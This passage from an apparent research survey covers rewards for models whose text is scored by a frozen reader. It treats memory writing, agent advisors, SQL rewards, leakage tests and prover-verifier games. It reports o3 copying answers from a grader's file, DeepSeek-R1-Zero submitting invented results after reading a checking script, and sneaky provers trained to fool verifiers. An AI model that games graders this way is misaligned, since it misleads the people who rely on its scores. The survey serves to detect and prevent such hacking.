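In practice, the *Mem-α* writer usually kept almost everything. Its memory of one set of encyclopedia passages was 10,100 tokens, compared with 10,600 for the source. The exception was a set of book chapters to be summarised, which it reduced from about 15,400 tokens to 2,200. Before training, the model kept far less on average, so much of what it learned may have been to leave less out.

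This behavior generalizes well to new material. After training on texts of up to 30,000 tokens, the writer scored 0.592 on a separate benchmark with texts of up to 474,000 tokens, compared with 0.502 for searching the original text. On one set of long conversations from that benchmark, however, it scored 0.520, below the 0.581 for search. Wang and colleagues left questions about contradictory information out of both training and testing, so their results don't show whether the writer corrects outdated facts.

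Later systems try to cover more of what a memory should contain. *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B* (2026) notes that a long record may hold hundreds of useful facts but come with only a few benchmark questions. Its training questions target the ways memory writing can fail, such as leaving out a fact or confusing an old state with the current one. Each piece of the text gets its own score. *DeltaMem* (2026) rewards changes to the memory directly instead of rewarding later answers. It notes that *Memory-R1* was trained on conversations from the main test benchmark, which makes that comparison easier for *Memory-R1*.

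In *All-in-One Memory* (2026), a separate model that sees the reference answer and the evidence scores each memory operation. This gives the writer more feedback but adds another judge that the writer could learn to satisfy. *MemBuilder* (2026) adds a length penalty and reports that accuracy rose while output length stayed stable, which it interprets as a sign that the penalty prevented padding.

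Good memories can also help a different reader. In *SaliMory* (2026), replacing a frozen 235-billion-parameter reader with a 9-billion-parameter one lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 64.8% with the trained memory writer, and from 70.9% to 58.6% with an untrained one. The trained writer's lead grew from 2.0 to 6.2 percentage points, presumably because the smaller reader was less able to make up for poor memories.

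### Tool descriptions and advice for agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running a program or booking a flight. For their software-repair agent, Asawa and colleagues combined success and cost in one reward:

R = 0 if the agent does not fix the fault

R = 0.5 + 0.5 · (40 − steps) / 40 if it does

Every success scores at least 0.5, so the advisor cannot gain by helping the agent fail quickly. A penalty for each action in every attempt, as some search agents use, would not guarantee this. The results on 49 test faults were:

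| Advisor | Faults fixed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2% | 19.1 |
| Untrained | 52.6% | 13.7 |
| Trained | 61.2% | 14.4 |

The untrained advisor reduced the number of steps but led to fewer successful repairs, while the trained one kept nearly all of the reduction without that loss. Its advice was also shorter and more practical. For a fault in a program's statistics, it gave a single command to find the relevant code, where the untrained advisor had given a long list of possible repairs. For Gemini 3 Pro, steps fell 17%, from 31.7 to 26.3. The paper's abstract gives 24.6% for this model, but that figure matches the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

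*AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) trained 8-billion-parameter advisors for agents based on Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Before each agent response, the advisor reads the conversation and the tool definitions, then gives advice or stays silent. The reward is the score for the completed task, with no separate terms for valid calls or cost.

That reward gives every piece of advice in a task the same credit, so *AdviSD* adds corrections. After an imperfect attempt, another model suggests where the advice should have been different. The advisor then learns from a copy of itself that sees this feedback. But some corrections target advice that doesn't affect the outcome. For example, if the agent already searches for flights correctly and fails only because it guesses a passenger number, more detailed advice about the search doesn't help.

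To find the useful corrections, the program measures how much the original advice changed the predicted response:

c = average [ log p(response | with advice) − log p(response | without advice) ]

The average covers the tokens of the response the agent gave. The advisor supplies the probabilities, so the method works with a closed reader whose probabilities are unavailable. A correction counts if c exceeds a threshold in either direction, or if the advisor gave no advice. The threshold is set so that only 5% of advice written for unrelated tasks would exceed it.

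The table shows accuracy on BFCL-v3, a test of tool use over several turns, as an average of three training runs:

| Advisor | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.9% |
| Untrained | 56.1% | 54.2% |
| Task reward only | 61.4% | 58.9% |
| Task reward and all corrections | 62.7% | 59.7% |
| Task reward and randomly chosen corrections | 62.9% | 60.6% |
| Task reward and selected corrections | 67.8% | 63.1% |

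Random selection used about as many corrections as the full method, so the choice of corrections mattered, not just their number. Agrawal and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which an advisor chooses between good and bad advice. Useful corrections teach it to choose good advice 80% of the time, and irrelevant ones 50%. If training uses only corrections, the log-odds of good advice settle at the average of the two targets, weighted by how common each kind of correction is. The advisor then chooses good advice 67% of the time if half the corrections are irrelevant, and 74% if a quarter are. As the advisor improves, it makes fewer avoidable mistakes, so irrelevant corrections make up a growing share unless something filters them out.

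The trained advisors also raised scores on four other tool benchmarks, by an average of 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.6 with Claude. An advisor trained for one company's model still helped the other company's model, but less than an advisor trained for that other model did.

A generator can also rewrite the tool descriptions that an agent reads. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) trains a generator across many tools so that it can improve a new tool's description from its formal specification alone. This is useful when trial runs of an agent using the tool would be expensive or unsafe.

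Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary for writing descriptions of a fixed set of tools. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) studied skill descriptions in a deployed system, where an agent uses them to pick the right skill for each request. A language model saw the agent's routing mistakes and rewrote each description once, which achieved most of the available improvement. A trained generator should have to beat that baseline.

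### Database queries that are right by luck

When a generator writes SQL, the language of database queries, its output goes to a fixed database instead of a reader. The usual reward is 1 if the query returns the same result as a reference query. A correct query can therefore earn the reward even if it is worded differently from the reference, but so can a wrong query that happens to return the same result.

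*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) gives an example in which the generator was asked how many different customers bought groceries in 2025 but wrote a query that counted orders. In the training database, each buyer had placed one order, so both counts were 10. In an altered copy where some customers had ordered more than once, the correct answer was 12 and the generator's query returned 15.

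Their remedy is to run the final query on hidden copies of the database as well. Let C₀ be 1 if the results match on the original and 0 otherwise, and let C₁ to C_K be the same for the copies. They tested two rewards:

strict reward = C₀ · C₁ · … · C_K

mean reward = C₀ · average(C₁, …, C_K)

Some copies change the correct answer, which exposes queries that just return a number seen earlier. Others keep the same answer but add records, such as cancelled orders or instalment payments, that reveal a particular mistake.

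Before any training, Rai and colleagues tested the strict reward on queries whose correctness they knew:

| Type of query | Accepted with one database | Accepted with hidden copies |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic mistakes | 29.5% | 16.8% |
| Deliberate exploits | 54.1% | 1.9% |
| Correct queries | 100% | 100% |

Only 7.8% of the realistic mistakes passed on a single larger database with 150 customers, fewer than on the copies. But every query that stated the answer outright or relied on particular record numbers still passed. Exposing these deliberate matches requires changing the answer, because more data only exposes accidental ones.

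**Training with the better check did not produce a better generator.** Rai and colleagues trained a 3.35-billion-parameter model three times with each reward, using the mean version for the hidden copies. On average, 8.4% of queries were correct on the original database and four new copies after training with the hidden copies, compared with 11.7% after training with one database. The hidden-copy runs differed from the one-database runs by −3.7, +1.2 and −7.2 points in the three pairs, so the difference could easily be chance. On Spider, a public benchmark, the hidden-copy runs scored 1.6 points higher on average but lower in one pair.

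The two rewards disagreed on only 5% to 7% of attempts, so using the better one could make little difference to training. The model rarely matched by luck on these questions, and it did so less often as training went on, even with the weaker reward.

Two more runs used 36 hard questions on which most early successes were lucky. The share of attempts that passed the original database but failed a copy rose from 59% to 73% when the reward used one database, and stayed at about 53% with the strict reward. The hidden copies thus kept lucky queries from becoming more common. Final accuracy was no higher (6.3%, against 7.1% with one database), since rejecting wrong queries doesn't help much when the generator almost never writes a correct one.

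In a small pilot, Rai and colleagues planted an exploit by adding a table to each database with saved answers to half of its questions. Copies of the databases contained the same saved answers, which were now out of date. The model never used the table on its own, so the researchers included examples of its use in the warm-up. The model then read the table in 16.9% of test attempts.

Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the habit with both rewards, reducing it to 2.1% with one database and 1.5% with the hidden copies. The weaker reward accepted many of these attempts, but their average reward was 0.65, compared with 0.88 for honest queries. The pilot used one run per reward and questions the model could often solve. On questions it could not solve, the saved answers would have been the better source of reward, and the habit might have grown.

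### Closing loopholes in the environment

Hidden copies make the check harder to fool. Designers can also change the agent's environment to remove opportunities to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on tasks such as searching logs and building data pipelines. The agents worked without a separate generator, and the benchmark did not train them.

In one task, the agent had to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, but one run of OpenAI's o3 copied the answers from a file meant for the grading program. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script, saw that it only checked for the required files and numbers, and submitted invented results with an empty model file.

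Thaman then hardened the environment by hiding the grader's files, protecting the scoring code, checking each step and varying intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). The 13 models' individual exploit rates average 4.6%, so the 6.5% probably covers a wider set of runs. Of the individual measures, stricter boundaries around the grading reduced exploits the most, by 41.5%. Restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%.

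The stable success rate suggests that the agents could usually do the work honestly and cheated because it was quicker. On harder versions of the same tasks, where honest work took about twice as many tool calls, exploit rates rose for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8% and DeepSeek-R1-Zero from 13.9% to 22.3%. This is consistent with the SQL pilot, where the exploit became less common because honest queries received more reward.

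An advisor paired with a frozen agent could learn to exploit the same loopholes. If the agent can read the grader's files, the advice "look in the metadata folder first" can earn a high end-task reward, and a KL penalty would hardly discourage it because it is ordinary English. Hiding the files blocks this exploit whether it originates with the advisor or the agent.

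## How can one tell whether a higher score is real?

A higher reward means that the scoring program accepts more of the reader's answers. This may be because the generator finds better evidence than before, or because it has learned to leak answers or exploit one reader's habits. A trainer can tell these causes apart by changing one part of the system and scoring again.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
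|---|---|---|
| Different reader | Tricks that work on one reader | Leaked answers, which any reader can copy |
| Different retriever | Queries fitted to one search engine | Guessed answers, which help with most search engines |
| Answer deleted from the generator's text | Leaked or guessed answers | Paraphrased answers and trivial sums |
| No evidence or false evidence | Answers from the reader's memory | The difference between good evidence and a stated answer |
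| Score kept out of training | Exploits of the reward | Flaws that both scores share |

### A different reader or retriever

Testing the text on a second reader can help show whether a higher score is real, because useful evidence should help both readers, while odd wording that exploits the first should not work on the second. The rewrites that raised BiDAF's score did not help BERT. The documents *s3* found did help readers it had not trained with.

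A stronger reader has fewer errors to correct, so a smaller gain with the second reader does not prove that the original gain was an exploit. Comparing the share of errors removed is fairer. An increase in accuracy from 40% to 45% removes one-twelfth of the errors, and so does an increase from 70% to 72.5%.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) studied how well text from 12 open reasoning models helps much smaller reader models. They took the reasoning behind correct answers, cut it off at various points, and gave each partial text to readers with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters. A reasoning model's transfer score is the readers' average accuracy over all the cut-off points.

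The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of questions correctly but came eleventh on transfer, while Kimi-K2-Thinking came first with 70% correct. The two readers ranked the 12 models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

Roytburg and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen reader favoured reasoning from models built on Qwen. On mathematics, using it instead of a 3.8-billion-parameter reader raised those models' transfer scores by 33 points and other models' scores by 24. A trick could likewise work on a whole model family, so the second reader should come from a different family from the first.

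None of these models had been trained on a reader's answers, so the study shows how ordinary reasoning transfers but doesn't show how a trained generator's exploits would transfer.

Testing with a different retriever works for the same reason, and it revealed the rewriters that improved one search engine's results but ruined another's. Such a failure matters only if the system may have to use a different retriever.

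### Deleting the answer

To test for leakage, a program deletes the reference answer from the generator's text and runs the rest of the system again. In the retrieval channel, it deletes the answer from the query and repeats the search. It must not edit the retrieved documents, because a good document usually has to contain the answer. As a control, the program deletes an unrelated word from the same text to measure how much a gap alone lowers the score.

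Roytburg and colleagues did something similar by discarding every partial text in which a detector found the correct answer. The table shows how some models' transfer ranks changed:

| Model | Mathematics | Science | Law-school logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 1 → 6 | 2 → 9 | 1 → 4 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 2 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 2 → 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 | 3 → 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 → 12 | 9 → 12 | 9 → 8 |
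| Magistral-Small | 12 → 10 | 8 → 5 | 12 → 11 |

Much of Kimi's lead came from texts that already contained the answer. On mathematics and logic, every other model stayed within two places of its original rank, but on science, half of the 12 models moved by at least three places.

The corrected ranks are approximate. The detector found only 74% of the leaks in a hand-labelled sample of mathematics sentences. Discarding texts also changes the mix of problems being scored. Removing texts that state the answer should make the task harder, but six models scored higher on mathematics after the correction, probably because the remaining texts came from easier problems.

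To find where the answer first appears in a reasoning text, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, divided each text into ten parts and gave four smaller models the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one condition the models had to answer immediately, and in the other they could continue the reasoning first.

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, readers that had to answer immediately mostly copied the answer from the text. In 94.5% of cases, they first answered correctly at or after the point where the text stated the answer. When readers could continue the reasoning, 88% of first correct answers came before that point. The same text can therefore supply an answer to copy or reasoning to build on, so a leakage test should let the reader work as it will in actual use.

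The 88% includes problems that a reader could have solved alone. But Cheng and colleagues examined 494 partial texts that turned a reader's failure into success before the answer appeared. About half gave an approach, and most of the others gave intermediate results.

Logic puzzles with many-part answers show why searching the text for the complete answer is not enough. When readers had to answer immediately, 40% of first successes came before the complete answer appeared, but on average 83% of its parts were already in the text when a reader first succeeded.

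Deletion also misses an answer given in another form, such as "20 + 4" for 24. *RORA* (2024) reports that restated answers distort older leakage measures too. It identifies words that may leak the answer, creates altered examples, and trains an evaluator to ignore those words. Because this evaluator is not the system's own reader, its scores may not reflect how the text affects that reader.

Hase and colleagues offer a way to score texts that leak without discarding them. They separate leaking from non-leaking texts by testing each text without its question, then average the two groups' gains:

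adjusted gain = ½ · (gain on leaking texts + gain on other texts)

Suppose 900 texts leak and raise accuracy by 40 points, while 100 do not leak and add nothing. The ordinary average gain is 36 points, and the adjusted gain, which weights the two groups equally, is 20. Reporting the two gains separately is more informative, because a 20-point average hides that the non-leaking texts did not help.

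*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that this adjustment can fail when leakage is very frequent. If 97% of 1,000 texts leak, the other 30 determine half the score.

### Removing or falsifying the evidence

Running the reader without any text shows what it can answer from memory. If it does as well without the generator's text as with it, the generator may only have stopped passing on misleading pages.

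If the reader cannot answer properly without the text, comparing its scores with and without the text will exaggerate the text's benefit. In *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026) gave reasoning written by four other models to seven readers. One reader, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, answered only 50 of 757 science questions correctly alone. Random guessing among the four options would give about 189 correct answers, so the model was probably not answering in the required format. The other models' reasoning corrected 95% of its errors, but may have done so partly by helping with the format.

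Giving the reader false evidence tests whether it relies on the text. Aggarwal and colleagues had each writer insert an error into its own correct reasoning and leave out the final answer. The altered reasoning turned 28% to 49% of the readers' correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the test set. The readers were told to use the reasoning, which probably made them more likely to follow it. Annotators judged about a quarter of a sample of altered texts incoherent, so some of the wrong answers may reflect confusion.

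The benefit of correct reasoning depended mainly on the reader, while the harm from altered reasoning depended mainly on the writer. On school mathematics, the share of errors corrected varied by 50 points between readers but only six between writers. The share of correct answers overturned varied by more than 60 points between writers and about 35 between readers. Writers differed partly because DeepSeek-R1 often refused to insert an error. Testing a text on several readers therefore gives a better measure of how useful it is, and drawing false evidence from several sources gives a better measure of how easily a reader can be misled.

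To check whether the reader uses retrieved documents, a program can replace the answer throughout them with a plausible alternative, such as "Doctor Doom" for "Doctor Strange". If the reader then answers "Doctor Doom", it is using the documents. The altered databases for SQL queries work the same way. But this test can't distinguish good evidence from a leaked answer, because a reader that follows the text will follow either as readily.

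### A score kept out of training

A trainer can also track a score that is not part of the reward, such as the accuracy of a second reader. If the reward keeps rising while this score stalls or falls, the generator may be learning something that raises only the reward.

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, trained two models to do medical calculations. They then removed stated answers from the models' reasoning and gave it to five other models:

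| Trained model | Its own accuracy | Other models' accuracy with its reasoning | Agreement among the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters | 11% → 18% | 30% → 29% | 11% → 39% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 12% → 45% | 25% → 44% | 25% → 46% |

Llama's reasoning became much more useful to other models. The DeepSeek model improved its own score, but other models given its reasoning still scored close to the 29% they averaged without any. They only agreed with each other more often, which doesn't show that they were more accurate, since Pal and colleagues found that models given the same reasoning often reached the same wrong answer.

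Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, saw a similar split within one training run. They rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for correct answers and regularly had a second model complete the trained model's unfinished solutions. Late in training, the trained model's accuracy held steady, but the second model succeeded less often. The trained models in both studies answered the questions themselves, but the same check works for a generator with a frozen reader.

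A held-out score can share a flaw with the reward, as may happen when both come from judges made by the same company. It also stops being independent once the trainer uses it to choose the best version of the generator. If 20 equally good versions have scores that vary independently with a standard error of 1.6 points, the highest will be about three points above the average by luck. Testing them on the same questions reduces this effect because their scores tend to rise and fall together. The final result should still come from questions that weren't used to choose the version.

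### Training with several readers

Instead of using other readers only as a test, a trainer can include them in the reward. The reward can be the readers' average score or the lowest of their scores. The table compares three texts by how often each reader answers correctly:

| Generator's text | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest hint | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
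| Trick that works on reader A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Leaked answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With reader A alone, the trick scores higher than the honest hint. Averaging the readers' scores makes the two equal, and using the lowest score puts the hint ahead. Neither the average nor the lowest score discourages leakage. Using the lowest score can also leave the generator with nothing to learn from if one reader almost always fails.

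Three readers would triple the number of reader calls. Choosing one reader at random for each question would avoid the extra calls. With GRPO, every attempt at a question should go to the same reader, or the generator will be rewarded for getting an easier reader instead of for writing a better text.

Lee and colleagues combined the trained model's own answer with one frozen reader. They cut off each solution at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length and had the reader finish it. The reader's success counted ten times as much as the trained model's own. The choice of reader affected the trained model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

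| Reader in the reward | Accuracy of the trained model |
|---|---|
| None | 76.2% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 74.0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 77.6% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 77.0% |

The trained model that wrote the solutions was also a Qwen model, so the Llama reader may have been less able to continue them. The differences are small, but they suggest that adding an unrelated reader can make results worse.

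Cutting solutions short removes many stated answers. In Roytburg and colleagues' mathematics texts, the answer typically first appeared about 87% of the way through. But a model could learn to state the answer in the first 30%, where no cut would remove it. Lee and colleagues found that their method helped the reader even when it saw only a very short beginning, and concluded that the beginnings had become more informative. Stating the answer early would also help the reader, and a deletion test would distinguish the two explanations.

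### Prover-verifier games

Another defence is to retrain the reader so that it learns to resist the generator's tricks. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions. A much smaller one, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct without seeing the reference answer. Each round had two stages:

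1. A new verifier learned from correct and incorrect solutions, including those written by provers in earlier rounds.
2. The verifier stayed fixed while the prover learned two roles. The "helpful" role earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that did.

The verifier was therefore frozen within each round but changed between rounds. In later rounds, sneaky provers generally needed more training to fool it. After the initial round, a verifier with one-hundredth of the prover's training compute resisted every tested attack for up to 8,000 steps, the limit tested. A verifier with one-thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to some attacks until round 4. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

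Kirchner and colleagues also measured legibility, meaning how easily someone can check a solution, by giving people 45 seconds to judge each one. Training only for correct answers made solutions longer and harder to judge, and those from late in training were largely unintelligible. Training with the game kept the helpful prover's solutions about as easy to judge as before, and many more of them were correct.

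The game produced fewer correct answers than training for correctness alone, a drop in accuracy known as the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) report accuracy of about 60% for the game and 80% for the correctness-only training. They tried to avoid this drop by training one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The translator earns reward for keeping the solver's answer.

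In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the solver with the translator 56.9%, and a prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%. The translator is meant to keep the solver's answer, and the nearly equal accuracy shows that it learned to do so. This doesn't show that the translator's text was easier to check, and Kim and Lee did not test legibility with people. They note that the ordinary prover had no separate space to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score.

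Roytburg and colleagues offer indirect evidence that text that helps a weak model is also easier for that model to check. On mathematics, the 3.8-billion-parameter reader raised fewer false alarms about errors in solutions from models with higher transfer scores (the rank correlation between transfer score and precision was 0.90). On graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared after they accounted for length, probably because the reader lacked the facts needed to check the reasoning.

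### What is lost when the reader changes

Once the reader also learns, a higher score no longer shows that the generator improved. The trainer has to save the old models and test every combination. For example:

| | Old reader | New reader |
|---|---|---|
| Old generator | 40% | 47% |
| New generator | 42% | 50% |

Here the new reader accounts for seven or eight of the ten points and the new generator for two or three. If the new generator scored only 35% with the old reader but 50% with the new one, the two models might have developed a private code, as in the translation game where "punk" came to mean "child".

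Updating the reader also makes scores from different rounds hard to compare, and the trainer has to remeasure how well the reader answers without help. The generator may work less well with a commercial reader that the trainer cannot update. Freezing the reader for a whole round, as in the prover-verifier game, at least keeps the scores within that round comparable.

### Auditing a five-point gain

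A query rewriter might raise a frozen reader's exact match from 40% to 45% on 2,000 questions by correcting 190 wrong answers while making 90 correct ones wrong. The standard error of the five-point gain would be about 0.8 points, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it, though another training run might give a different result.

The table shows invented results for five possible causes. Each number is the gain over searching with the original question, in percentage points:

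| Cause of the gain | Different reader | Different retriever | Answers deleted from queries | Model judge instead of exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better searches | 4.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Guessed answers | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| Habits of one retriever | 4.5 | −1.8 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Habits of one reader | 0.4 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Pages that lead the reader to word answers like the references | 2.1 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

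The trainer should also run the reader without documents. If it scores 33%, the documents are useful, but if it scores 45%, the rewriter may only have stopped the search results from misleading the reader.

Actual results are likely to be mixed. Suppose the gain is 4.5 points with a different reader, 4.1 with a different retriever and 4.7 with a model judge, but only 1.9 after deletion. About three of the five points then depend on guessed answers. Deleting the reference answer cannot reveal wrong guesses, so the trainer next looks for any proposed answer in the queries and divides the questions accordingly:

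| Rewriter's query | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a correct guess | 420 | 55.0% | 80.0% | +105 |
| Contains a wrong guess | 180 | 40.0% | 20.0% | −36 |
| Contains no guess | 1,400 | 35.5% | 37.7% | +31 |

The rewriter guesses on 600 questions and is right on 70% of them. On more obscure questions, it might be right only 30% of the time. If everything else stayed the same, correct guesses would add 45 correct answers, wrong guesses would remove 84, and the other queries would still add 31. The five-point gain would become a loss of 0.4 points.
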